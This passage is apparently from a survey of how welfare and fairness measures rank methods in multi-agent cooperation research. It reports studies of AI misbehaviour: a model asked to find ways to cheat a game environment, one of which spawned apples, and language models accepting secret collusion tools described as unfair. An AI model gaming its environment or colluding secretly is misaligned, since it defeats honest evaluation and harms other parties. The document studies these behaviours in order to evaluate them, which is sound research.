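| Total | 320 | 280 | 360 | C, A, B |
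| Maximin | 20 | 70 | 40 | B, C, A |
| Sen's measure | 65 | 70 | 60 | B, A, C |
| Geometric mean | 66.9 | 70 | 74.3 | C, B, A |

No two functions give the same ranking. None ranks A first, although A has the highest median return (100, compared with 70 in B and 65 in C).

The scores are easier to compare as equity equivalents, a term used in *Welfare as Simple(x) Equity Equivalents* (Berger and Emmerling, 2017). An equity equivalent is the equal return per agent that someone judges to be as good as the actual, unequal returns. Outcome C is worth 90 each by the total divided by four, 74.3 each by the geometric mean, 60 each by Sen's measure and 40 each by maximin. B is worth 70 each by all four measures, so the choice between B and C depends on whether C is worth more than 70 each.

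The functions differ in the weight they give to one more apple for a poor agent. In C, an apple for the poorest agent counts the same as one for the richest under the total, about 5 times as much under the geometric mean and 7 times as much under Sen's measure. Under maximin, only an extra apple for the poorest agent counts.

Sen's measure weights agents by rank, as E does. With four agents, the weights are 1/16, 3/16, 5/16 and 7/16, from richest to poorest. The measure equals the average of the lower return when two agents are drawn at random with replacement. The geometric mean instead becomes more sensitive to an agent's return as that return gets smaller. If the poorest agent in A had 2 apples instead of 20, Sen's measure would fall from 65 to 57, but the geometric mean would fall from 66.9 to 37.6.

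### Does one number suffice?

Perolat and colleagues' claim that no single number can adequately track a group needs an argument, which has three premises.

A single score must lose information. For example, the geometric mean is 50 both for two agents with 50 each and for two agents with 100 and 25. Anyone trying to find out what went wrong in a group needs to tell these cases apart. But ranking outcomes by a welfare function means judging tied outcomes to be equally good, so the lost information matters to the ranking only if that judgement is wrong.

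Researchers often need to rank training methods. Someone who compares two methods on the four measures and recommends one has decided, at least roughly, how much return a gain in equality is worth. Reporting the four measures separately leaves this decision to the reader. A reader may reasonably refuse to rank some pairs of outcomes, but then cannot say which method is better.

The remaining premise, that any weighting is a value judgement, is also true. But reporting U alone is a value judgement too, because it gives every apple the same weight.

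Some economists would deny that the choice of weights is arbitrary. In 1955 John Harsanyi argued that if a group's choices between risky options are rational in the standard sense, and respect whatever its members unanimously prefer, then the group must be maximising a weighted sum of its members' utilities. This is a serious argument for using collective return, especially for learning agents, which are trained to maximise their reward. It is weaker if apples stand for food or income, because a hungry agent probably benefits more from an extra apple than a well-fed one does. The argument also implies that if two agents want a prize that cannot be divided, giving it to one of them is as good as tossing a coin for it, because the sum is the same. Many people reject this because the coin toss seems fairer.

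The claim that one number is not enough is right when the aim is to describe a group, since no single number can show both how well the group did and why. The claim is unproven when the aim is to evaluate groups, because a single number can rank them, although people who disagree about fairness will want different numbers.

### Do sustainability and peace belong in the score?

All four functions use only the agents' returns. Sustainability (S) and peace (P) should be separate terms in the score only if they matter in ways the returns do not capture.

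Suppose two groups in Harvest each eat 1,000 apples and share them equally. One group strips the map by step 500, while the other eats steadily and leaves enough apples for more to grow. The second group seems better, mainly because we imagine it continuing to eat after the episode. If the world ended at step 1,000, the remaining apples would benefit no one. On this view, sustainability is a forecast of returns after the episode ends, and the best way to account for them is to run a longer episode or assign a value to the remaining stock.

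Timing could still matter because a person who eats only early on would go hungry later. An agent that eats 2 apples per step for 500 steps and then nothing has the same return as one that eats 1 per step for 1,000 steps. Berger and Emmerling's framework can account for timing, since it allows an equity equivalent across time as well as across individuals. The 2017 formula for S would be a poor way to do so, because it gives higher scores to groups that simply eat late.

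Suppose two groups have identical returns, but agents in one spend a quarter of the episode in time-out. In the commons game, a tagged agent loses only the apples it misses, which its return already reflects, so adding peace (P) to the score would count those apples twice. But if the game models people driving one another off a fishing ground, being attacked is bad in itself, and the reward does not include that harm.

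Someone who wants to include peace for this reason has to decide how many apples each agent in play is worth. For example, one group might eat 900 apples with an average of 8 agents in play, while another eats 400 with an average of 12. If the score adds a fixed number of apples for each agent in play, the second group scores higher only when that number is above 125, and nothing in the game determines whether 125 is too high.

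### Equality times productivity

Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2021), in *The AI Economist*, trained a neural network to set income taxes in a simulated economy. Four or ten agents gather wood and stone, trade them and build houses for coins. Some agents earn up to three times as much per house as others. Every 100 steps the network, which the paper calls the planner, can change the tax rates, and the simulation divides the revenue equally among the agents. In one set of experiments, the planner's objective was equality times productivity:

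score = (1 − N/(N − 1) × Gini) × total coins

This resembles Sen's measure, but the factor N/(N − 1) reduces the richest agent's weight to zero. With four agents, the weights from richest to poorest are 0, 2/3, 4/3 and 2. With two agents, the score is twice the lower amount, so (100, 10) and (20, 10) both score 20. The planner gains nothing from the richest agent's extra coins unless taxes pass some of them to the others.

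The other objective, which Zheng and colleagues call utilitarian, also differs from the plain total because it weights each agent's utility in proportion to 1 divided by income, then takes the average. Utility subtracts the labour an agent has done. If utility were only coins, this average would be the harmonic mean, which gives even more priority to the poorest than the geometric mean does. It would rank the three earlier outcomes B, C, A, as maximin does.

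Zheng and colleagues compared the planner with a tax formula derived by the economist Emmanuel Saez, a simplified US federal income tax and a free market with no taxes. With four agents on the main map, the planner beat the Saez tax by over 8% on the utilitarian objective and by over 12% on equality times productivity. The Saez tax always beat the federal tax on the utilitarian objective, but often lost to it on equality times productivity, especially with ten agents. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes more generally that the method's welfare ranking depends on the choice of welfare function.

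The free market always had the highest productivity and the lowest equality, so no tax improved on it by productivity alone. In *The AI Economist* (2020), the first paper on the system, the planner's taxes raised equality by 47% and lowered productivity by 11% compared with the free market. The product of equality and productivity therefore rose by about 31% (1.47 × 0.89 ≈ 1.31).

The product of collective return and equality, U × E, never falls when one agent gains and nobody loses, and changing the units of U does not affect its ranking. A sum can lack both properties. In the previous section's example, two agents earn either 10 each or 50 and 40. Over 1,000 steps, U is 0.02 or 0.09 per step, and E is 1 or 0.94. The score U + 2E is 2.02 for the first outcome and 1.98 for the second, so it ranks the outcome that is worse for both agents higher. If U were measured as a total instead, the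 same formula would rank the second outcome higher.

Multiplying the measures does not guarantee balance, however. *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 large language models on distributing tasks among 12 smaller models. The score was fairness × efficiency, where fairness was 1 minus the Gini coefficient of the number of tasks each recipient got, and efficiency was correct answers per unit of cost. According to the paper, this form stops an allocator from scoring well by pursuing one goal at the complete expense of the other. Yet a simple rule that favoured the most efficient recipients scored 31.24, more than any of the language models, with a fairness of only 0.25, the same as if 3 of the 12 recipients shared all the tasks equally. Its efficiency of 122, against 54 for the best-scoring language model, DeepSeek-V3-0324, more than made up for the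 inequality.

The published scores also differ from the product of the published averages, probably because Shi and colleagues calculated a score for each of the 63 test cases and then averaged those scores. Multiplying the averages would put Claude Sonnet 4 first among the language models (0.490 × 68.93 = 33.8), but it is fifth on the leaderboard.

### When agents disagree about what is fair

The choice of welfare function can also affect how agents behave. In *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021) studied learning agents that have to settle on one of several cooperative outcomes. In their simplest game, two players each choose Bach or Stravinsky. They get 4 and 1 if both choose Bach, 2 each if both choose Stravinsky, and nothing if they choose differently.

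The total is higher for Bach (5 against 4), but maximin selects Stravinsky. The Nash product is highest if the players choose by tossing a coin that both can see, which gives them 3 and 1.5 on average, for a product of 4.5 against 4 for either concert. Each choice follows a reasonable principle, but two players who follow different principles may end up with nothing.

Stastny and colleagues trained agents to cooperate according to a chosen welfare function, either the total return or one that penalises inequality, and to punish partners that defected. They then paired agents from separate training runs. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and Coins, which have one obvious form of cooperation, these pairs typically still cooperated. In the bargaining games, they did slightly worse when both agents followed the same welfare function and much worse when they followed different ones. In a bargaining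 version of Coins, some agents treated a partner's cooperation under a different welfare function as defection and punished it.

Agents did better when each had a set of acceptable welfare functions and switched between them when it noticed that its partner was following a different one. Cooperation then failed only if the two sets had no function in common. But this flexibility can be exploited, because an agent that accepts two functions ends up following the one its partner insists on.

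In a symmetric game, tossing a fair coin between the two best outcomes is optimal under every impartial welfare function, meaning one that gives the same score when agents swap returns. When agents differ, as when an apple is worth more to some of them, the optimal outcome can depend on the welfare function, so a researcher who scores the group with only one function favors that function's optimum. Stastny and colleagues avoided this by scoring each outcome under every welfare function used in the experiment, on a scale from 0 for failed cooperation to 1 for that function's best outcome, and keeping the highest score.

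The method is fair to agents that follow different principles, but it can undervalue compromise. For example, if the functions were the total and maximin, both concerts would score 1 and the coin toss only 0.9.

### Baselines, negative returns and the order of averaging

The Nash product works only if every return is positive. A single return of zero makes the whole product zero, so (100, 100, 100, 0) and (1, 1, 1, 0) tie. Two negative returns give a positive product, so −10 and −30 score higher than 10 and 20. The raw Nash product would be meaningless in Gallego's Cleanup, where permanent cleaners lost reward.

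The standard form therefore subtracts from each agent's return a baseline, which is what the agent would get if cooperation failed. The choice of baseline can change the ranking. In the example above, C beats B with a baseline of 0, but with a baseline of 20 the product is 6.25 million for B and 6.12 million for C. A then scores zero because its poorest agent gained nothing over the baseline. In Harvest, the baseline could be the return from standing still, from random play or from selfish learners. Researchers would have to agree on one before comparing methods.

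However, the ranking by Nash product does not depend on the units of each agent's reward. Doubling all of the fourth agent's rewards would double every product and leave the ranking at C, B, A. It would change the ranking by total from C, A, B to C, B, A.

The Gini coefficient is erratic when the total return is near zero, but Sen's measure avoids this problem because it multiplies the coefficient by the mean return, which cancels the division by the total. Sen's measure equals the mean minus half the average gap between two agents, counting each agent paired with itself, and is defined for any returns. For returns of 30, 0 and −30, E is undefined but Sen's measure is −13.3.

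This works only with the original Gini formula. The modified formulas that keep E between 0 and 1 cause a new problem when the mean is negative. If every agent loses 20, the score is −20 × 1 = −20. If the average loss is still 20 but E is 0.5, the score is −20 × 0.5 = −10, so the more unequal group scores higher.

Sen's measure does keep the Gini coefficient's indifference to where in the ranking a transfer takes place.

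As with E, averaging over episodes before or after applying the function can change the result for every function except the total. If two agents get 16 and 4 in one episode and 4 and 16 in the next, the geometric mean is 8 in each episode, but 10 if the researcher first averages each agent's returns. Berger and Emmerling show that the order of aggregation matters in general when a welfare measure aggregates over individuals and also over time or risk.

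### Reporting the whole list

The alternative is to publish every agent's return and use only comparisons that need no weights. One outcome Pareto-dominates another if no agent does worse and at least one does better. B dominates (60, 60, 60, 60), so we can reject the latter without a welfare function. Dominance on U and E is a less reliable test. Returns of (50, 40) do not dominate (10, 10) on that test because E is lower, even though both agents do better.

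Pareto dominance can rank few pairs of outcomes when there are many agents. If each agent were equally likely to do better under either outcome, independently of the others, one outcome would dominate the other half the time with two agents, one time in eight with four, and about one time in 500 with ten.

Researchers can rank more pairs of outcomes if they assume that it does not matter which agent gets which return, because they can then sort the returns before comparing them. Stastny and colleagues give the example of payoffs of (15, 10) and (1, 11). Neither dominates the other as written, because the second player prefers 11 to 10. Once sorted, they are (15, 10) and (11, 1), and the first is better in both places, so no impartial welfare function that values higher returns would choose (1, 11) over (15, 10).

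A researcher can also assume that moving reward from a richer agent to a poorer one, without reversing their order, never makes the outcome worse. Two groups can then be compared by the combined return of their poorest agent, poorest two, poorest three and so on. If one group's sums are all at least as high as the other's, none of the four functions will rank it lower. B beats (100, 60, 60, 50) in this way, although everyone in B earns less than 100.

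| Combined return of | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| The poorest agent | 20 | 70 | 40 |
| The poorest two | 120 | 140 | 90 |
| The poorest three | 220 | 210 | 170 |
| All four | 320 | 280 | 360 |

B has the highest total return for the poorest agent and for the poorest two, A has the highest for the poorest three, and C has the highest for the whole group. Anyone choosing between them therefore has to state how much the poorer agents' returns should count.

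## How the choice of measure changes which method looks best

The method that looks best in a paper depends on which measures the researchers report, how they calculate them and which partners the agents play with. Readers usually see a few averages for each method and take the method with the highest numbers as the best.

### What papers report

In their 2023 review, Du and colleagues write that all the methods they reviewed used collective return as a measure. They name three whose inventors also reported sustainability and equality: inequity aversion, the imitation method from the 2019 reciprocity study, and gifting, in which agents can give reward to one another. The review's list of measures does not include peace.

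Most other measures fitted one method or one game. The researchers who introduced gifting counted gifts, and those who studied norms tracked how likely agents were to fire at one another. Others measured the waste cleared in Cleanup, or the share of coins that agents took in their own colour in Coins. Such measures help explain a result, but they often can't show which of two methods is better, since a group that cannot give gifts has no gifting rate to compare. Du and colleagues called for a new set of general measures to replace these specific ones.

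Researchers still choose different measures. The table covers six papers from 2026, including *Why Study Emergent Behavior When You Can Regulate It?* (Caftory, Zemach and colleagues, 2026), which trained agents in Harvest on a learned reward.

| Paper | From the 2017 set | Other measures |
|---|---|---|
| *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* | U, E, S, P | |
| Gallego (March) | U, E, S | |
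| Oin and colleagues | U (as average resources), Gini coefficient | Share of individuals who cooperate |
| *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* | U, E | Total cleaning and how evenly agents share it |
| Caftory and colleagues | U, E, S, P | |
| Mohamed and colleagues | U, and S in Harvest | Lowest return, Nash welfare |

All six papers report some version of collective return and five report equality, but only two report peace. Gallego defines peace and shows it to the language model but leaves it out of the results. The 2025 paper *Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games via Conflict-Aware Gradient Adjustment* reports the geometric mean of returns, the Gini coefficient and the Jain index.

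The extra measures can favour a rival over the method a paper proposes. *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* tests its own method, DRIVE, in a version of Harvest where the rewards that agents learn from change during training. A rival method, MATE, was more peaceful than DRIVE under all but one type of reward change. Whether this counts against DRIVE depends on what its agents' tags achieved, which peace does not measure.

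### Ranking one set of results three ways

Gallego's March 2026 study reports three measures for nine methods in each of two games, so readers can check how much the ranking depends on the measure. A language model, either Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, writes a program that must pass a safety check and a 50-step trial. Ten copies then play five test episodes with different random seeds. The model sees the results and revises the program, three times in all. Gallego ran this whole process three times for each combination of game, model and type of feedback.

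With "reward only" feedback, the model received its previous program and the average return per agent. With "all measures" feedback, it also received U, E, S and P with a short definition of each. "First attempt" means the program before any feedback. In every case the model was instructed to seek the highest reward per agent, and any other measures were included only as information.

The three comparison methods were GEPA, a Q-learner and a hand-written rule. GEPA rewrites Gemini's instructions instead of the program. The Q-learner is a simple reinforcement learner whose agents share one table of action values and train on a mixture of their own reward and the group's average. The hand-written rule sends each agent to the nearest apple, and its agents never fire or clean.

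Each table lists the methods in order of U, with the rank on each measure in brackets. In Gathering the results were:

| Method | U | E | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini, all measures | 4.59 (1) | 0.97 (1=) | 502.7 (2) |
| Gemini, reward only | 4.58 (2) | 0.97 (1=) | 502.5 (3) |
| Gemini, first attempt | 3.71 (3) | 0.79 (6) | 443.2 (7) |
| Claude, all measures | 3.53 (4) | 0.84 (4) | 452.7 (6) |
| Claude, reward only | 3.47 (5) | 0.72 (7) | 402.9 (8) |
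| GEPA | 3.45 (6) | 0.91 (3) | 496.2 (4) |
| Claude, first attempt | 1.85 (7) | 0.52 (9) | 298.6 (9) |
| Nearest-apple rule | 1.29 (8) | 0.54 (8) | 489.5 (5) |
| Q-learner | 0.77 (9) | 0.83 (5) | 508.2 (1) |

The Q-learner collected about a sixth as much as the best programs but had the highest sustainability, by five or six steps. That lead probably comes from a slow start. A group that collects apples steadily throughout a Gathering episode has a sustainability of about 500, while a group that finds its first apple at step 16 and then collects steadily has 508.

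Other pairs of methods also rank differently depending on the measure. Gemini's first attempts earned more than the programs that Claude revised using all measures, but they were less equal and less sustainable. GEPA earned slightly less than those Claude programs but scored higher on equality and sustainability.

In Cleanup the results were:

| Method | U | E | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini, all measures | 2.75 (1) | 0.54 (2) | 432.6 (1) |
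| Gemini, reward only | 1.79 (2) | 0.13 (4) | 386.0 (2) |
| Claude, all measures | 1.37 (3) | 0.09 (5) | 294.6 (3) |
| Claude, reward only | 1.14 (4) | −0.47 (7) | 233.0 (5) |
| GEPA | 0.77 (5) | −1.75 (8) | 209.5 (6) |
| Gemini, first attempt | 0.45 (6) | −0.45 (6) | 274.1 (4) |
| Nearest-apple rule | 0.10 (7) | 0.61 (1) | 16.4 (9) |
| Q-learner | −0.16 (8) | 0.20 (3) | 208.6 (7) |
| Claude, first attempt | −1.01 (9) | −3.06 (9) | 137.0 (8) |

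The nearest-apple rule, which never cleans, is the most equal method. Its ten agents split about 100 apples fairly evenly, eating them at step 16 on average, and then had almost nothing to eat for the rest of the episode. The best programs earned an average of 275 per agent, but their cleaners lost 1 reward for each use of the cleaning beam, which widened the gaps between agents. Multiplying the average return by the equality score E, as Sen's measure does, gives roughly 149 for the best programs and 6 for the nearest-apple rule.

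The nearest-apple rule ranks last on sustainability in Cleanup, so a reader who sees that column alongside collective return and equality is unlikely to be misled by the rule's equality score. In Gathering, collective return shows how poorly the Q-learner does. Gallego's table marks the best value only among programs from the same model in the same game, so it never marks a comparison method as best, whatever that method scores.

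### Equality scores as low as −15.9

One of Claude's first attempts in Cleanup has an equality score of −15.9. The 2017 formula can give a score this low when the group's total return is barely above zero. For example, if nine agents earn 100 each and the tenth loses 850 by cleaning, the total return is 50 and equality is −16.1.

A less extreme score can reflect a stable division of labour. If two permanent cleaners lose 900 each and the other eight agents earn about 321 each, the total is 770, which matches GEPA's U of 0.77, and E is about −1.5, close to its published −1.75. Gallego reads the published E as a sign of free-riding, which is consistent with this example.

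Negative totals are a bigger problem, because the formula then gives an E of at least 1. The Q-learner's totals in Cleanup are all negative, with U between −0.28 and −0.06, but its reported E ranges from −0.37 to 1.00. Gemini's first attempts include a U of −2.32, but their highest reported E is 0.73.

For the language models' programs, the ranges presumably cover all fifteen test episodes, so the code must treat negative totals differently from the printed formula. These figures could fit the formula if the ranges covered averages over several episodes, some with positive totals, but the ranges can't be over the averages of the three runs. Three values between −7.90 and 0.93, one of which is −7.90, average at most −2.01, and the published average U for Claude's first attempts is −1.01.

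Setting E to 1 for every negative total would contradict Gemini's maximum of 0.73, and setting it to 0 would contradict the Q-learner's range. Dividing by the absolute value of the total would fit all the published numbers. For returns of 10, −10 and −30, this would change E from 1.89 to 0.11. Dividing this way keeps E at or below 1 but sets no lower limit, so a total near zero can still produce a score like −15.9. The paper prints only the formula, so the use of the absolute value is a guess.

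The treatment affects the experiment as well as the table, because the language model saw these scores. In the prompt, a negative E was described as a sign of a highly unequal group. But when a group nearly breaks even, a large negative E may mostly reflect the small total, and a model that relied on the prompt's description would try to fix inequality when that wasn't the main problem.

### When the same return calls for opposite corrections

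Gallego also found that programs written with all the measures matched or beat those written with the reward alone. In Cleanup, the gain in U was 54% for Gemini and 20% for Claude. In Gathering, it was nearly zero for Gemini and 2% for Claude.

Gallego's explanation is that a group with too few cleaners can earn the same total in Cleanup as a group with too many, a problem the study calls "feedback aliasing".

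Suppose two groups of ten agents each earn 1,900 in total. In the first, two cleaners lose 500 each and the other eight earn 362.5 each. In the second, five cleaners lose 300 each and the other five earn 680 each. The average return is 190 in both groups, so a language model cannot tell from it whether to add or remove cleaners. The model can tell from equality (E) and sustainability (S). E is 0.27 in the first group and −0.29 in the second. S would probably be lower in the first, where waste builds up and the apples stop growing.

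The programs fit this account. With all measures, Gemini's program sent more agents to clean as waste increased and moved them to where one shot would clear the most. With the reward alone, only four of the ten agents ever cleaned. Each began cleaning when waste reached a fixed level, from 15% to 45% of the river, and fired from wherever it stood. Gallego says Gathering has no such ambiguity, since the programs only need to reduce the overlap between territories.

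However, the experiment did not isolate the effect of the numbers. The longer prompt also included definitions, with references to preserving resources over the episode and a note that cleaning does not reduce peace, and these alone could have prompted better cleaning. Giving the model the definitions without the values would test this, as would showing it only E or only S. Gallego leaves partial feedback of this kind to future work.

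Equality (E) and sustainability (S) are also weaker evidence for the method than collective return (U). Both versions of the prompt asked for reward, so the gain in U comes from a fair comparison. Only one version showed the model its E and S scores, and a model that sees a score may try to raise it.

### Training on the measure that will judge the method

A method can gain an advantage on a measure before training begins if its settings are chosen by that measure. Mohamed and colleagues tuned each learner twice, once for collective return and once for Nash welfare. To compute Nash welfare, they add 1 to each agent's return, take the geometric mean, and subtract 1, so an agent with zero return lowers the score without reducing it to zero.

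In Clean Up, the learner with the highest collective return observes the other agents' actual rewards, and the one with the highest Nash welfare estimates them. The most productive group had a Nash welfare of only 70, because its richest agent ate a third of the apples while its two poorest did 96% of the cleaning. The group trained with the forecasting version of inequity aversion shared the work and had a Nash welfare of 270, though it collected about 12% less.

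In Commons Harvest, learners that observed actual rewards collected the most in total, but nearly all the extra went to one agent, and their Nash welfare was lower than that of ordinary learners. A control whose agents ignored one another had the highest Nash welfare. The paper's proposed method did not come first on either measure.

Caftory and colleagues go further and train the agents on the measure itself. After each episode of Harvest, a program scores the whole group, for example by U. A neural network then learns to predict which of two episodes scored higher. It assigns a reward to each observation and action, adds these up over an episode and turns the two sums into a probability:

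P(first episode is better) = e^(first sum) / (e^(first sum) + e^(second sum))

If the sums are 3 and 1, the probability is about 0.88. When the network is wrong, training adjusts its predicted rewards. The agents learn from these rewards instead of the apples, so they can receive a signal at every step even though the score arrives only at the end.

One version adds up the rewards of all the agents in an episode. The other compares the records of single agents, giving each record the judgement made of its whole group. In the first version, but not the second, the network learned to give less reward for an apple with no neighbours than for one with four.

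When the objective was collective return (U) alone, both versions escaped the collapse that trapped agents rewarded for apples, but equality (E) fell steadily in the second version. When the objective was U × E, the groups did worse at first than with U alone, but equality remained high at the end. Caftory and colleagues report that for every pair of measures, the added measure improved and U did not get worse. These results come from one game with five runs per condition.

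The high equality under U × E shows that the network turned a group score into useful rewards for individual agents, which is difficult. It is weak evidence that the groups became fairer in any sense beyond E, because training targeted E. The fall in equality under U alone is more informative about the method's side effects, because training neither rewarded nor penalized E directly.

The choice of baseline also affects which method looks best. Caftory and colleagues compare their agents with agents trained to collect apples with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common learning algorithm. They also reproduced the 2017 results with an older algorithm. Its agents collapsed and then recovered without any social objective, but only after much longer training. They suggest that their method may work partly because it stores episodes from before the collapse. A baseline with the same stored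 episodes, trained on the group's pooled reward, would show how much the learned reward adds.

Judging a method by its own training objective is normal when that objective is exactly what the researcher wants, but misleading when a group can score well for the wrong reason. For example, agents trained only on sustainability (S) could score well by leaving every apple until the end of the episode. A similar concern applies, less strongly, to agents trained to dislike unequal rewards and then scored on equality. A measure outside the objective, such as the return of the worst-off agent or the number of living patches, gives a more independent test.

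Gallego shows that a program can score well on U and S by cheating. The programs could read the live game and therefore also alter it, so Gallego asked Claude Opus 4.6 to look for ways to cheat. It found five, one of which created new apples at every step. An agent using it among nine nearest-apple agents earned 999 instead of 17, and the group reached a U of 5.99 and an S of 500.5, higher than any program in the Cleanup comparison. Gallego found no sign of cheating in the ordinary runs, but a search that kept whichever program scored best on U and S would have kept this one.

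### Scores among strangers

Most of these results come from self-play, whereas the Melting Pot suite tests trained agents among unfamiliar ones. According to Du and colleagues, its expanded version has more than 50 games and over 250 such tests. Each test is scored by the per-capita return of the agents under evaluation, excluding the returns of the unfamiliar agents.

The table compares such a test with self-play, using invented results for two groups in Harvest. Agents in both groups harvest carefully. Those in group A never tag, while those in group B tag any agent that takes the last apple in a patch.

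| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play with 16 agents: return per agent | 100 | 95 |
| Self-play: E | 1 | 1 |
| Self-play: S | 500 | 500 |
| Self-play: P | 16 | 15.8 |
| With 14 of them and two greedy strangers: per-capita return | 35 | 80 |

In self-play, group A scores at least as well as group B on all four measures, but two agents from outside the group are enough to ruin group A's orchard. None of the four measures shows what would happen if an agent broke the rules.

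Gallego's cheating experiments include an example of this, although the attacker broke the rules by teleporting onto apples. It earned 34 among agents that never clean. Among agents running a well-optimised program, it earned 1,000, the most possible, because their cleaning kept the apples growing.

Per-capita return is the same whether fourteen agents earn 80 each or one earns 1,120 and the rest earn nothing. It also leaves out what happens to the strangers that the scored agents play with, so a single visitor can score well while stripping its hosts' patches. Du and colleagues distinguish visitors, which may have to adapt to local conventions, from resident majorities, which have to maintain the public good whoever joins them, so a high score means something different in each role.

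Exploitation can also come from inside a group. *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (Zeng and Rudzicz, 2026) tested whether language models would accept a secret message channel or secret strategic hints in a text version of Cleanup with four agents. The offer described each tool as unfair to the other players, and a tool worked only if a chosen partner also accepted. Ten of the twelve models accepted both tools at least 98% of the time. The other two refused, but accepted the same tools when the wording was neutral.

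In games with four small open models, the allied pairs gained a lasting lead over the other players, and equality (E) fell. E measures how equal the returns are but ignores which agents earned them, so its fall does not show that two agents conspired. Zeng and Rudzicz therefore report results for the allied agents and the others separately, which any study with distinct types of agent could do.

### What a report needs to include

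The most useful addition is a list of every agent's return in each run. Readers can use it to calculate U, E, the Jain index, the lowest return and any welfare function, including ones the researchers did not choose. But averaging the list across runs can hide inequality. Suppose one of five agents collects all 1,500 apples in each of three runs, but a different agent does so each time. Averaging each agent's returns across the runs gives 500, 500, 500, 0 and 0, so E is 0.6, although it was 0.2 in every run. Mohamed and colleagues avoid this by ranking the agents by return within each run and then averaging the returns at each rank across runs.

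A report also needs to define each measure and give its unit, because the same name can refer to different quantities. If nine of twelve agents are in play on average, P is 9 by the 2017 definition and 0.75 in Caftory and colleagues' paper, which divides by the number of agents. *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* describes S as "the average number of time steps at which apples are collected". Read literally, that is a count of steps, whereas the 2017 measure is an average time. The same paper does state that it calculates all four measures from the game's original rewards, not the altered ones used in training. Definitions should also cover edge cases such as a negative total or an agent that never eats.

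Du and colleagues note that published results vary substantially even for the same algorithm on the same task, so the number of runs and the spread matter as much as the average. Measures of spread need to be labelled because papers use different ones. Gallego gives the lowest and highest values, Caftory and colleagues give standard errors over five runs, and Mohamed and colleagues give 95% intervals over eight. With five runs, a 95% interval extends about 2.8 standard errors either side of the average, so error bars that show one standard error make the same results look almost three times as precise.

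Test episodes cannot replace training runs. In a caption, Gallego counts three runs with five test episodes each as fifteen independent runs, but the five episodes from each run use the same program and show only how its results vary. To keep tuning separate from testing, Mohamed and colleagues choose settings on three seeds, then freeze those settings and train from scratch on eight new seeds. A report should name the measure used to choose the settings, since a method tuned for U has an advantage on U.

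Finally, researchers should report whether they average returns before or after calculating the metric. Mohamed and colleagues average each agent's return over the last 20,000 steps of training and then calculate Nash welfare and the lowest return, so agents can score well by taking turns from one episode to the next. Gallego appears to calculate equality in each episode and then average the scores, so taking turns across episodes does not help, and one extreme episode can strongly affect the average. For example, if the fifteen episodes behind the equality score of −3.06 for Claude's first attempts include one at −15.9, the other fourteen average −2.14.
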